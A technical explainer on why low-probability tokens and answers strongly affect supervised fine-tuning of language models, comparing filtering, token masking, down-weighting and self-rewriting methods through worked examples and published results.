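# Filtering, Regenerating and Down-Weighting Unlikely Fine-Tuning Data: Costs and Benefits

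## Why unlikely examples have a large effect in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model to reproduce given answers. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, and afterwards to teach it a domain, a format or the use of a tool. The training set consists of demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers written by a person or another model. The starting model (the model before the fine-tuning in question) might have produced some of these answers anyway, but it gives others a very low probability. Training on these unlikely answers can make the model memorise individual samples and lose abilities it had.

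Researchers have proposed three remedies. Filtering removes unlikely answers, or single unlikely words, from training. Regeneration has the model write new answers. Down-weighting keeps all the data but gives the unlikely parts less weight. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) argue in *InfoSFT* that these remedies often suppress behaviours the model has yet to learn. Judging this objection requires knowing how unlikely examples affect a model during training and what kinds of content are unlikely.

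### The measures

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For any demonstration, the model therefore gives each token of the answer a probability p, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The standard loss on a token is −log p, which is zero at p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. SFT adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

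The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so every long answer is improbable. An answer of a hundred tokens, each with p = 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Researchers compare answers of different lengths using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. The same answer has a perplexity of only 1.1. A single token's perplexity is 1/p, so a token with p = 0.01 has a perplexity of 100, the same as a guess among a hundred equally likely tokens.

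Entropy describes the whole next-token distribution, not just the demonstrated token. It is the sum of −p log p over the vocabulary, so it is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. A demonstrated token can therefore be improbable either because the model spreads its probability over many tokens (high entropy) or because it puts nearly all of it on one other token (low entropy).

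Text sampled from the current model is on-policy data, and text from any other source is off-policy. On-policy text contains improbable tokens only about as often as the model's probabilities imply, while off-policy text can contain any number of them. KL divergence measures how far training has moved a model. It defines the distance of one distribution, P, from another, Q, as the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) computes this divergence between the starting model and the fine-tuned one on the new task's prompts, and reports that it predicts how much earlier ability the model loses.

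The last measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It applies where a program can check answers. If a single sample is correct with probability c, at least one of k is correct with probability 1 − (1 − c)^k, so a model with a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 56% chance of solving it at least once in 16. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@16 to test whether a model can still produce good answers. That matters for reinforcement learning (RL), a later stage of training in which the model samples its own answers and a reward determines which of them become more likely.

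### Rare and improbable

The literature uses the word "tail" for two different things. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, uses it for examples that are rare in the dataset. A collection of bird photographs, for instance, has many pictures of common species from common angles and a long tail of subpopulations with a single picture each. Malladi and colleagues use it for answers to which the model gives too little probability. Rarity can be counted from the dataset alone, whereas an answer's probability depends on the model and changes during training.

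An example can be common in the dataset but unlikely under the model, or the reverse. Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on 70,000 answers that open with a special tag that introduces the reasoning. The tag is standard in that dataset, but the model gave it a low probability before fine-tuning. A single multiplication problem in a set of legal letters would be rare, but a capable model would predict its answer with near certainty.

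A word's frequency is loosely correlated with the probability p that a model assigns to it. *Learnability-Informed Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) groups the tokens of a fine-tuning set called s1K by frequency. The average confidence of the model LLaDA rises gradually over four orders of magnitude in frequency, from 0.68 for tokens that occur 10 to 100 times to 0.88 for those that occur more than 100,000 times. *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty* (2026) reports that the correlation between a word's frequency and its −log p weakens as models grow, so word counts are a worse substitute for p in the larger models people now fine-tune.

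### The pull of one token

Take one position in a demonstration, with y the demonstrated token and z the logits. Writing out the softmax, the loss is

−log p(y) = −z(y) + log Σ exp z(v),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Its derivative with respect to the demonstrated token's logit is p(y) − 1, and with respect to any other token's logit it is that token's own probability, p(v). A training step moves against the gradient. It raises the demonstrated logit with a force of 1 − p and lowers all the others, in proportion to their probabilities, by the same total amount.

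A token's pull is one minus its probability, so a token at p = 0.01 has a pull of 0.99 and a token at p = 0.9 has a pull of 0.1. If a hundred-token answer has ten tokens at p = 0.01 and ninety at p = 0.9, the ten unlikely tokens supply slightly more than half of the total pull. Across a dataset, the average pull is one minus the average token probability. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured that average probability before any fine-tuning. It was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, about 0.5 for medical reasoning and about 0.01 for puzzles with letters drawn out of text characters, which gives average pulls of 0.19, about 0.5 and about 0.99.

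The pull on a token's logit, 1 − p, cannot exceed 1, while the loss has no upper limit. Going from p = 0.01 to p = 0.0001 doubles the loss, from 4.6 to 9.2, but raises the pull only from 0.99 to 0.9999. The difference is that the pull lasts longer for the less likely token, which has roughly twice as far to rise, in logits, before the model gives it even odds.

These results concern logits, but training changes parameters. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to parameters with a lower bound. If the parameters can move the logits in every direction, the parameter gradient for a token is at least a constant times 1 − p. The paper concludes that less likely tokens inevitably produce larger parameter gradients, but the bound is a little weaker than that. The minimum gradient rises as p falls, but a likely token's gradient can still be far above its minimum.

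The entropy of the model's prediction also affects the size of the gradient, but only modestly. Suppose the target token has probability p = 0.01 and one other token has 0.98. The step then pushes the target's logit up by 0.99 and the other token's down by 0.98, and the gradient over all logits has a length of about 1.4. If ninety-nine other tokens instead share the remaining 0.99 equally, the upward push on the target's logit is the same, but the length is about 1.0. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) attribute forgetting mainly to the first case, which they call a confident conflict. They may be right, but a factor of 1.4 in the length of the logit gradient can hardly be the whole reason.

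### SFT as a reward of 1/p

Another way to write the same gradient makes unlikely tokens look far more dangerous. In RL by policy gradient, the model samples an answer, and the update is the reward multiplied by the gradient of that answer's log probability. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) rewrite SFT in this form in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They replace the fixed demonstration with samples from the model, count only the samples that match the demonstration exactly, and correct for this change by dividing by p, the probability the model gives the demonstration. SFT then looks like RL with a reward of 1/p for the demonstrated answer and zero for any other answer. The reward is about 1.1 at p = 0.9 and 100 at p = 0.01, and it has no upper limit. Wu and colleagues infer that unlikely answers cause disproportionately large gradients and make training unstable.

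The two descriptions are compatible because the model would rarely sample the unlikely answer. A reward of 100 that arrives one time in a hundred contributes 1 on average, as does a reward of about 1.1 that arrives nine times in ten. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) explains that the sampling probability cancels the 1/p in expectation and that the logit gradient stays bounded. SFT also never does the sampling, so it avoids the wild swings that a rare, huge reward would cause in real RL.

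The 1/p reading holds up only as a comparison between SFT and RL. An RL rule that gave a fixed reward of 1 for the demonstrated token would pull its logit by p(1 − p) on average, which is 0.0099 at p = 0.01 and 0.09 at p = 0.9. On-policy learning therefore has almost no effect on tokens the model rarely produces, while SFT pulls hardest on them. Wu and colleagues treat this as a defect and derive a down-weighting rule from it, but it could equally be seen as the reason to use demonstrations at all.

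### Three harms

Complaints about SFT on unlikely data run together three kinds of damage, and a remedy for one need not help with the others.

One problem is fitting a single sample when many answers would do. As Sabbaghi and colleagues stress, a demonstration is one draw from a large set of good answers. Minimising the loss pushes its probability towards 1 and lowers the probability of the others, including valid paraphrases. The extreme case is memorisation. Under Feldman's definition, made for classifiers, a model has memorised an example if it gets it right after training with it but probably would not after training only on the rest of the data. Training on more reference answers, the obvious remedy, helped only a little when Liu and colleagues tried it. Using three per prompt instead of one gave small gains on some tasks, but accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions,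 went from 34.1% to 33.5%, which is too small a drop to mean much but shows no sign of the expected gain.

Forgetting is the loss of abilities outside the fine-tuning data. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, measure it as the average fall in accuracy on a set of other tasks, alongside the gain on the target task. In one example, Diao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 19,000 mathematics answers from a much larger model. The fine-tuned model's average mathematics score rose from 68.3 to 69.4, but its score on a Chinese test of pronoun resolution fell from 85.2 to 74.5. *MixSD* (2026) offers the hypothesis that a model can learn likely tokens with minimal change to its parameters, whereas unlikely tokens force changes that disrupt its earlier behaviour.

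SFT can also make a model worse at the task it is supposed to teach. Wu and colleagues trained several models on 100,000 mathematics solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 40.1% to 54.0% on MATH500, a broad test, but fell from 6.7% to 2.5% on AIME24, a hard competition. The 1.5-billion-parameter version fell from 15.9% to 12.6% on OlympiadBench. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the 7B model's fall there is little more than one problem per attempt at the test. But Sabbaghi and colleagues found a similar split. Their smaller model nearly doubled its score on MATH500 but dropped from 34.9% to 31.3% on AMC, another competition, where its pass@8 fell from 63.4% to 54.4%. Llama-3.1-8B, which started near zero on these tests, mostly gained. The harm seems to occur in models that already had some ability at the target task.

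### Four kinds of unlikely token

An invented demonstration shows what kinds of tokens can be unlikely. The prompt asks how many months the warranty on a Corvane heat pump lasts. The demonstrated answer is "Righto. WORKING: the warranty runs for 7 years, and 7 × 12 = 82. ANSWER: 82 months." In this example, the seven-year figure is true but new to the model, and the developer wants every answer laid out under these capitalised labels. The arithmetic is wrong, since 7 × 12 is 84. The probabilities below are also invented.

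| Token | Kind | p | Where the other probability lies | Pull (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Righto" | replaceable wording | 0.01 | "Sure", "Certainly", "The" and many more | 0.99 |
| "WORKING" | new format | 0.001 | ordinary ways to begin a sentence | 0.999 |
| "7" (years) | new fact | 0.05 | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 0.95 |
| "82", first time | error | 0.002 | almost all on 84 | 0.998 |
| "82", second time | the same error, copied | 0.97 | scattered | 0.03 |

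Replaceable wording is probably the most common kind of unlikely token when the model already knows the subject. Liu and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro label the tokens of reference answers as core or trivial and computed their probabilities under Qwen3-4B-Base. Core tokens clustered at high probability, while most low-probability tokens were trivial. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026), which examines reasoning traces that models wrote themselves, likewise finds "Okay", "Alright" and "Just" among the most frequent low-probability tokens, along with expressions of doubt such as "confuse". However, Liu and colleagues used only two labels, with no category for errors or unfamiliar formats. Their test shows that the two groups differ in distribution, but not that any particular unlikely token is dispensable.

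The reasoning tags described above are a new format, and the character puzzles require a new skill. Nearly everything in the puzzles is unlikely, including the essential parts. New facts and errors are harder to tell apart. Diao and colleagues found specific names, rare technical terms and noise among the tokens where the model was confident and the demonstration contradicted it.

The pull on the first four tokens in the table is almost identical, so standard SFT teaches the arithmetic error about as strongly as the warranty period. Sorting by p does not separate errors from useful tokens either. A cut-off at 0.02 would remove the opening word, the first wrong sum and the label that the developer most wanted, but keep the copied error, which is likely because the model has just read it. Entropy helps somewhat because it is low at the first "82", where the model strongly predicts 84, and higher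 at the "7", where the model is uncertain. But if the maker used to give a five-year warranty and the model had learned this, the "7" would also contradict a confident prediction, and entropy would not distinguish the correct update from a mistake.

Feldman proved a similar result about rare examples. A learner cannot tell from a single example whether it is a useful but atypical case or a worthless outlier, so it must fit both to learn the useful ones. In his calculation for 50,000 samples from a long-tailed distribution, about 17% of the samples occur only once, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the achievable rate of about 15%. His theorem covers classifiers and counts in the data, so these figures can't be assumed to apply to p.

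## Filtering out unlikely responses and tokens

Filtering out a whole answer also removes its likely tokens, while filtering out a single token leaves the rest of the answer in place.

### Loss truncation

Researchers first filtered by loss to clean noisy data. In *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, Kang and Hashimoto (2020) trained models to write headlines for news articles and argued that a high loss often indicates a bad reference headline. They read 300 headlines from the Gigaword dataset and found that 35% required facts that were not in the source text, such as the day of the week. Training on such headlines teaches a model to invent facts. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest. More than 80% of the headlines with a loss above 40 required such facts.

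Loss truncation first trains on all the data, because losses early in training are poor indicators of quality. It then uses the last 10,000 examples to estimate the loss that only a chosen fraction c of examples exceed, and from then on skips every example whose loss is above that threshold.

The justification rests on a different measure of distance. A single reference that the model considers impossible makes the average log loss infinite. Total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, can never exceed 1. Kang and Hashimoto proved that its square is at most

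½ KL + 2c + c²,

where the KL divergence compares the kept data with the model. If the model fits 90% of the data perfectly and c is 0.1, its distance from the full data is at most √0.21, or about 0.46, however unlikely the dropped tenth was. The bound is loose, but the ordinary bound from log loss would be infinite in this case.

Human raters judged the resulting headlines more factual than those from other training methods, and as factual as the human references. But the method depends on bad references having a higher loss, and *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation* (2024) reports that it works less well when they do not. The headline task also suits the method. A headline should never add a fact missing from the article, so an unlikely fact is usually an error. When developers fine-tune a model to teach it new facts, the same rule would remove the facts they want it to learn.

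In *Error Norm Truncation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out that the same low token probability can have three causes: many continuations are possible, the model has not yet learned the context, or the token is wrong. Their method instead drops tokens with a large logit gradient, which is largest when the model is confident in a different token. On a translation task, removing the 60% of sentences with the highest loss lowered the score from 34.4 to 32.2 BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Their own criterion lowered it to 33.1 and random removal to 30.6. Selecting sentences by loss was therefore better than selecting them at random, but removing that many still made translation worse.

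### Choosing among whole answers

Dropping an example loses the prompt as well as the answer, and good prompts are harder to collect than good answers. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (Zhang, Dai and Peng, 2025) presents GRAPE, a method that keeps every prompt and discards only alternative answers. GRAPE gathers several answers to each prompt from different models or existing datasets, keeps the one or more that the starting model gives the highest probability, and then trains the model on them with ordinary SFT. The published formula uses the probability of the whole answer without correcting for length, so it favours shorter answers unless the code adds a correction.

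In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues took about 80,800 coding, mathematics and logic prompts from the UltraInteract dataset. Six larger models wrote additional answers, and the researchers removed those with wrong results. GRAPE then selected as many answers per prompt as the original dataset had, an average of about 3.5. The comparison set had three times as many answers, drawn at random from the same pool.

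A second experiment used the public training data of two open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. GRAPE kept one answer for each of 350,400 prompts that had at least two different answers. The largest comparison set had 1.58 million examples, 4.5 times as many. The table gives scores averaged over each experiment's tests.

| Starting model | Experiment 1: GRAPE | 3 times the data | Experiment 2: GRAPE | One random answer per prompt | 4.5 times the data |
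|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.3 | 32.7 | 31.9 | 28.1 | 26.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.5 | 31.7 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 39.4 | 48.6 | 46.1 | 42.4 |

GRAPE beat the larger sets every time, but these comparisons exaggerate the value of choosing likely answers. Most of Qwen's 17-point advantage in the first experiment comes from mathematics, where the model trained on three times the data did very badly. On one test that asks for a program to solve word problems, that model scored 22.8% and GRAPE's scored 66.3%, while on two of the three coding tests the two were within two points. In the second experiment, the largest set also contained prompts that GRAPE's set lacked. The fairest comparison is with training on one random answer per prompt, which keeps the prompts and the number of examples the same. GRAPE scored 2.5 to 3.8 points higher there. Training on the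 least likely answers apparently gave scores 5 to 6 points below GRAPE's. The paper labels that row "Highest", presumably for highest perplexity.

Discarding all but the most likely answer can lower performance. When Zhang and colleagues chose only among UltraInteract's original answers, Mistral-7B scored 29.8 with the single most likely answer per prompt and 32.7 with all of them. One random answer per prompt, drawn from the enlarged pool, gave 27.1. Training on the answers that fit the model most closely doesn't give the best results either. Llama-3.1-8B scored 36.8 after training on the original answers but only 29.4 after training on answers from an already fine-tuned copy of itself.

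It is unclear why likely answers help. Zhang and colleagues expected them to change the starting model less, and they measured how far the parameters moved. The parameters moved less with GRAPE's answers than with the least likely ones, but the gap was under half a percent for all three models, which can hardly explain a difference of 5 points.

Whether GRAPE keeps a new format depends on the pool of answers. If only one of three candidate answers to the heat pump prompt from the previous section uses the labels "WORKING" and "ANSWER", GRAPE will probably choose one of the others, and the format disappears from the training set. If all three use the labels, the format stays however unlikely it is, because GRAPE only compares answers to the same prompt. The same applies to facts. GRAPE could choose a wrong answer of five years over the correct answer of seven, which is why the check for correct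 results in the first experiment matters.

### Masking single tokens

Masking a token removes it from the loss but leaves it in the text, so the model still uses it as context when predicting later tokens. Training code already masks the prompt, which the model should use as context but not learn to generate. *Explainable Token-level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-tuning Datasets* (2026) describes how the code replaces a token's label with a default value, often −100, that excludes it from the gradient. Tokens in the answer can be masked the same way.

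The alternative to masking a token is to replace it with a placeholder. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tried both during pretraining. Masking keeps the context coherent, but the model may still form some representation of what the masked tokens mean. A placeholder prevents this but leaves gaps in the text. The fine-tuning methods below all use masking.

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, introduced Selective Token Masking (STM) while investigating why models forget less when they train on their own answers. The starting model, which was already instruction-tuned in their tests, computes the probability of every token in each reference answer in a single pass. STM masks all tokens with a perplexity above 2.5 (a probability below 0.4), and SFT trains the model on the rest. Scoring the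 374 training problems of MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, took 4.5 minutes of GPU time with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

This cut-off removed between 21% and 26% of the tokens for most of the models tested. STM can mask even the model's most likely token, for example one with p = 0.35 when the other 0.65 is spread over many alternatives.

Ordinary SFT on MBPP lowered Llama's score on MBPP itself from 59.3% to 57.9%, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 72.6% to 18.5%. With STM, the scores were 61.1% and 75.4%. Gemma 2 2B fell from 51.1% to 40.0% on MBPP with ordinary SFT and stayed at 51.1% with STM, so the mask prevented the loss but didn't improve the model on the task it was trained for.

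Wu, Tam and colleagues also tried different cut-offs when training on MATH, a set of competition problems. The last column below averages the paper's reported accuracies on the four tests that were not the target of training. It does not use the paper's summary percentages for forgetting because they do not always match those accuracies.

| Model | Perplexity cut-off | Masked if p is below | Tokens masked | MATH (%) | Average of four other tests (%) |
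|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | before fine-tuning | – | – | 28.1 | 49.5 |
| | no mask | – | 0% | 21.7 | 26.7 |
| | 1000 | 0.001 | 2.5% | 23.3 | 28.0 |
| | 25 | 0.04 | 9.3% | 27.0 | 46.0 |
| | 2.5 | 0.4 | 23.8% | 30.3 | 48.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | before fine-tuning | – | – | 31.4 | 57.6 |
| | no mask | – | 0% | 25.8 | 48.7 |
| | 1000 | 0.001 | 1.7% | 27.7 | 54.8 |
| | 10 | 0.1 | 11.0% | 33.0 | 58.5 |
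| | 2.5 | 0.4 | 22.2% | 33.4 | 58.0 |

Most of the protection comes from masking the least likely tenth of the tokens. For Llama, tokens with p between 0.1 and 0.4 make up half of those that STM masks, and masking them made almost no difference to either column, though Gemma gained another 3 points on MATH from the stricter cut-off. A developer worried about what masking discards could therefore start with a much looser cut-off than 2.5.

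To check that the choice of tokens matters, Wu, Tam and colleagues masked a quarter of the MBPP tokens in three ways. Compared with its score before fine-tuning, Llama did about 3% better on MBPP, the target task, when they masked the least likely tokens, 10% worse when they masked tokens at random, and 15% worse when they masked the most likely ones.

The evidence on forgetting is less clear. The paper gives Llama's average loss on other tasks with the random mask as 7% in one table and 40% in another. For Gemma, the random mask reduced the loss from 38% to 9%, although it left about three quarters of the unlikely tokens in training. If the lower figures are right, masking a random quarter of the tokens prevents most of the forgetting in this experiment, and the choice of tokens affects only the rest.

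The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also mattered. At a rate 200 times smaller than the standard one, ordinary SFT on MBPP lowered Llama's other scores by only 1.6%, rather than 34.7%, and slightly improved its MBPP score. STM still did a little better on both measures. Its advantage at the standard rate is partly because that rate is too high for ordinary SFT on so few examples.

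Masking worked less well when a larger model selected the tokens. When Gemma 2 9B selected them for the 2B model, the 2B model's MBPP score fell 7% below its original level, but the score held steady when the 2B model selected its own. Wu, Tam and colleagues suggest that some tokens that are hard for the smaller model are easy for the larger one, so the larger one doesn't mask them.

### ProFit and replaceable wording

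Liu and colleagues mask unlikely tokens for a different reason, to stop a model from overfitting to one phrasing of an answer. Their method, ProFit, is based on the premise that unlikely tokens are mostly replaceable wording. The main evidence for this premise is their labelling test from the previous section, in which most unlikely tokens were trivial.

They also trained models only on the tokens above a probability cut-off, or only on those below it. Training on the tokens above it worked better than ordinary SFT at every cut-off they tried, and training on the tokens below it worked worse. The second result supports the premise only weakly, because a model trained only on the unlikely tokens also misses most of each answer, and would probably do badly even if those tokens were valuable alongside the rest.

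STM's masks are evidence against a strong form of the premise. In the MATH data, they covered many numbers and mathematical symbols, which carry content rather than wording. Llama and Gemma still improved, and Wu, Tam and colleagues conclude that the models learned from the surrounding text. A mask can evidently help even when it removes some content.

ProFit computes p with the current model at every training step and masks tokens at or below the cut-off. It divides the remaining loss by the full length of the answer, so a heavily masked answer has less influence overall. Liu and colleagues trained on 2,000 demonstrations and averaged scores on five tests of science, mathematics and instruction following.

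| Starting model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | ProFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 14.7 | 28.5 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.9 | 41.4 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 53.1 | 51.2 | 58.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 23.1 | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.1 | 26.7 | 27.0 |

The large gains are all in the Qwen3 family, and for the 4B model they come mainly from avoiding the damage done by ordinary SFT. SFT reduced its GSM8K score from 82.5% to 55.4%, while ProFit raised it to 87.6%. GSM8K and an instruction-following test account for about nine tenths of ProFit's lead over SFT. OLMo and Llama, which had more room to improve and whose scores did not collapse under SFT, gained half a point or less from the mask.

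Some results point to a loss of knowledge. Llama scored 21.4% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond with ProFit and 23.3% with ordinary SFT. ProFit's scores on the test also fell slightly when the cut-off was raised, though they stayed above those of ordinary SFT. Liu and colleagues suspect that rare names fall into the low-probability range. They limit their premise to reasoning and mathematics, and warn that unlikely tokens may add stylistic variety to creative writing.

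### What a mask removes

The table compares how three rules treat the tokens in the heat pump answer, using the invented probabilities from the previous section. The rules are STM's cut-off, a cut-off of 0.1 that Liu and colleagues use in several analyses, and a mask on the least likely fifth of the tokens, which here is one token out of five.

| Token | Kind | p | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.1 | Lowest 20% |
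|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Righto" | replaceable wording | 0.01 | masked | masked | kept |
| "WORKING" | new format | 0.001 | masked | masked | masked |
| "7" (years) | new fact | 0.05 | masked | masked | kept |
| "82", first time | error | 0.002 | masked | masked | kept |
| "82", second time | copied error | 0.97 | kept | kept | kept |

Both cut-offs remove all four kinds of unlikely token. This stops the model from learning the wrong sum and the odd greeting, but also the warranty period and the format. Keeping the copied "82" does little harm, since it only teaches the model to repeat the result of its working. Because masked tokens stay in the context, the model also learns what comes after "WORKING" without learning to write the label, and it won't use what it learned there if it never starts an answer with that label.

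In *Surprise Masking*, Tyagi, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used this effect to try to train a model on users' code without teaching it private details. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 11,250 chats about a code library that appeared after the model's training data ended. They planted 100 invented private values, such as account numbers, each in 100 chats. Given roughly the first three quarters of each value and 128 attempts to complete it, the model trained without a mask completed 66.3% of the values at least approximately. The strongest mask reduced this to 2.3%.

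In another dataset, each of ten invented users had a harmless habit, such as separating statements with semicolons. The mask reduced the share of tasks on which the model showed the habit from 23.6% to 1.3%. A random mask of the same size reduced it to 8.5%. Masking can therefore suppress both facts and style, even when the training data repeats them many times.

The model still learned to use the library. It had solved none of the library's tasks before training, and masking did not noticeably reduce its performance on them afterwards, so masking does not necessarily block all new learning. The design may have helped. Tyagi and colleagues score windows of two or four tokens instead of single tokens, so an isolated unlikely token among likely neighbours can stay unmasked. They also had labelled examples, which they could use to predict how much useful code each cut-off would mask.

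Without such tuning, probability is an imprecise filter. Tyagi and colleagues used the same scores to find passwords and keys in real code. Credentials were generally much less likely than ordinary code, but any single cut-off also caught too much ordinary code, and specialised detectors did better.

### Cut-offs, percentages and rescoring

A fixed cut-off removes more when the data is harder for the model. On mathematics, where the average token probability can be around 0.8, a cut-off of 0.4 leaves most of the answer in training. On the character puzzles from the previous section, the average was about 0.01, so at most 2.5% of the tokens can have a probability of 0.4 or more. STM would mask the others, leaving almost nothing to learn from.

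Masking a fixed percentage of tokens guarantees that most of the data stays in training, but it doesn't account for how unlikely the masked tokens are. If even the least likely fifth of the tokens in an easy dataset have a probability of at least 0.8, a 20% mask removes tokens that the model already predicts well. In the table above, the same mask removes only the label the developer wanted and keeps the wrong sum.

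The methods also differ in when they score tokens. STM scores them once with the frozen starting model, so a masked token stays masked however much the model changes. ProFit rescores them at every training step, so a masked token can be unmasked if it becomes likely enough. This takes no extra computation because training already computes these probabilities.

However, training doesn't directly raise the probability of "WORKING", because the label is left out of the loss. To pass a cut-off of 0.1, it would have to become a hundred times more likely through training on other tokens. That could happen if some prompts ask for the steps and the model already gives the label a probability above 0.1 after them, since training on those examples might make it more likely elsewhere. If the label is below the cut-off in every demonstration, rescoring may never bring it back. Rescoring can also remove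 tokens if training on other examples makes them less likely.

Loss truncation rescores examples during training and drops a fixed percentage with the highest loss. A dropped example can return when its loss falls, but only if another takes its place, so the amount of discarded data stays about the same even after the model has learned most of what it can.

### Training against rejected tokens

Some researchers go further and train the model to make rejected tokens less likely. In *Forgetting*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025) first fine-tune a copy of the starting model on a separate part of the data. They then compare each token's loss under the copy with its loss under the original. They label the 70% of tokens whose loss fell most as positive and the rest as negative. Training minimises the loss on the positive tokens and increases it on the negative ones, whose weight grows from zero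 to about 0.25.

Llama-3.2-3B averaged 46.9 over five tests with ordinary SFT, 48.8 when training ignored the negative tokens, and 52.2 when training made them less likely. Llama-3.1-8B scored 51.0, 55.1 and 59.3. These figures show each method at its own best setting, and ignoring worked best with half the tokens rejected. When both methods rejected 30% of tokens, the 3B model scored 48.4 with ignoring and 52.2 with the other method.

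The same experiments compared ignoring whole answers with ignoring single tokens. With whole answers ignored, the 3B model scored 46.4, slightly less than with ordinary SFT and 2.4 points less than with single tokens ignored. For the 8B model, ignoring single tokens was better by 2.9 points. Taheri and colleagues explain that most answers mix useful and misleading tokens, so removing a whole answer also discards its useful tokens.

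Training against rejected tokens, instead of ignoring them, makes selection mistakes more harmful. The push against a negative token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, like the pull in ordinary SFT, so it grows as the token becomes less likely. A useful token that lands in the negative group therefore becomes less likely than it was before training. When Taheri and colleagues rejected 60% of the tokens, performance fell sharply, which they attribute to informative tokens among the rejected ones.

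Their selection rule depends on how much a token's loss falls after some training, whereas a probability cut-off depends on how high the loss was at the start. This difference matters for new formats. "WORKING" would start with a very high loss, but if it opens every answer, the fine-tuned copy would soon predict it. Its loss would then be among those that fell most, so the rule would keep it. A one-off error like the first "82" would probably stay unlikely under the copy and end up among the negative tokens, but so might a warranty period that appears in only one demonstration.

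## Regenerating training answers with the model itself

Regeneration has the starting model write a new answer to replace the original, so the prompt stays in the dataset and most of the new answer is likely under that model. Masking a token or dropping an answer removes it from training without replacing it.

The methods differ in how far they depart from the original answer. In rewriting, the model sees the reference answer in its prompt and puts it in its own words. When the model answers afresh, it sees only the question, and the developer keeps the correct answers. In on-policy self-distillation, the answers are not fixed in advance. The model writes an answer without seeing the demonstration, and a copy of the model with the demonstration in its prompt supplies a better prediction for every token.

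### Rewriting the reference answer

*Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Yang, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposes having the model rewrite the training answers before fine-tuning to reduce forgetting. The prompt contains the instruction, the reference answer and the request "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." SFT then trains the model to produce the rewritten answer from the instruction alone. For mathematics, a program compares the final results of the rewritten and reference answers. If they differ, the reference answer stays in the training set.

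In the heat pump example, the model might write "Sure! The warranty lasts 7 years, so 7 × 12 = 84 months." This answer uses the model's own greeting, keeps the new fact and gets the arithmetic right, but it omits the two labels. Because 84 does not match the reference's 82, the check rejects the new answer and restores the original with its error.

Yang and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat. In the table, "safe under attack" is the share of harmful requests that the model handled safely when an attacker's suffix was added to each. "Preferred" is the share of its answers that GPT-4 preferred to those of an older model.

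| Training data | Answers | Function calls | School mathematics | Coding | Safe under attack | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 19.6 | 29.4 | 13.4 | 88.9 | 66.0 |
| Function calls | original | 34.8 | 21.5 | 9.8 | 87.3 | 35.5 |
| | rewritten | 36.6 | 29.1 | 15.2 | 94.4 | 67.7 |
| School mathematics | original | 17.9 | 31.9 | 12.2 | 54.8 | 23.4 |
| | rewritten | 17.9 | 34.4 | 14.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 |
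| Coding | original | 3.6 | 23.2 | 18.9 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| | rewritten | 8.0 | 24.9 | 18.3 | 88.7 | 76.1 |

Models trained on the original and the rewritten answers did about equally well on the task they were trained for. The function-call scores of 34.8% and 36.6% are consistent with a test of 112 items, on which they would differ by two answers. Rewriting had a much larger effect on how the model responded to other prompts. After the model was trained on the original mathematics solutions, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers only 23% of the time, probably because those solutions are terse and the model became terse too. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed with either kind of answer, so training on the original answers seems to have harmed how the model responds more than what it knows.

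Rewriting did not fully protect safety. Training on rewritten solutions to harmless school mathematics problems still lowered the share of safe replies under attack from 89% to 66%, so rewriting prevented only about a third of the drop caused by the original solutions. It also only partly protected the coding ability of a newer model, Llama 3 8B. When Yang and colleagues trained that model on function calls, its coding score fell from 59.8% to 54.3% with the original answers and to 56.1% with rewritten ones.

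### Answering afresh

If a program can check the answers, the model can also generate them without a reference answer in its prompt. Chen and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model and trained it on all the correct ones. They describe this as a typical first step when no human answers exist.

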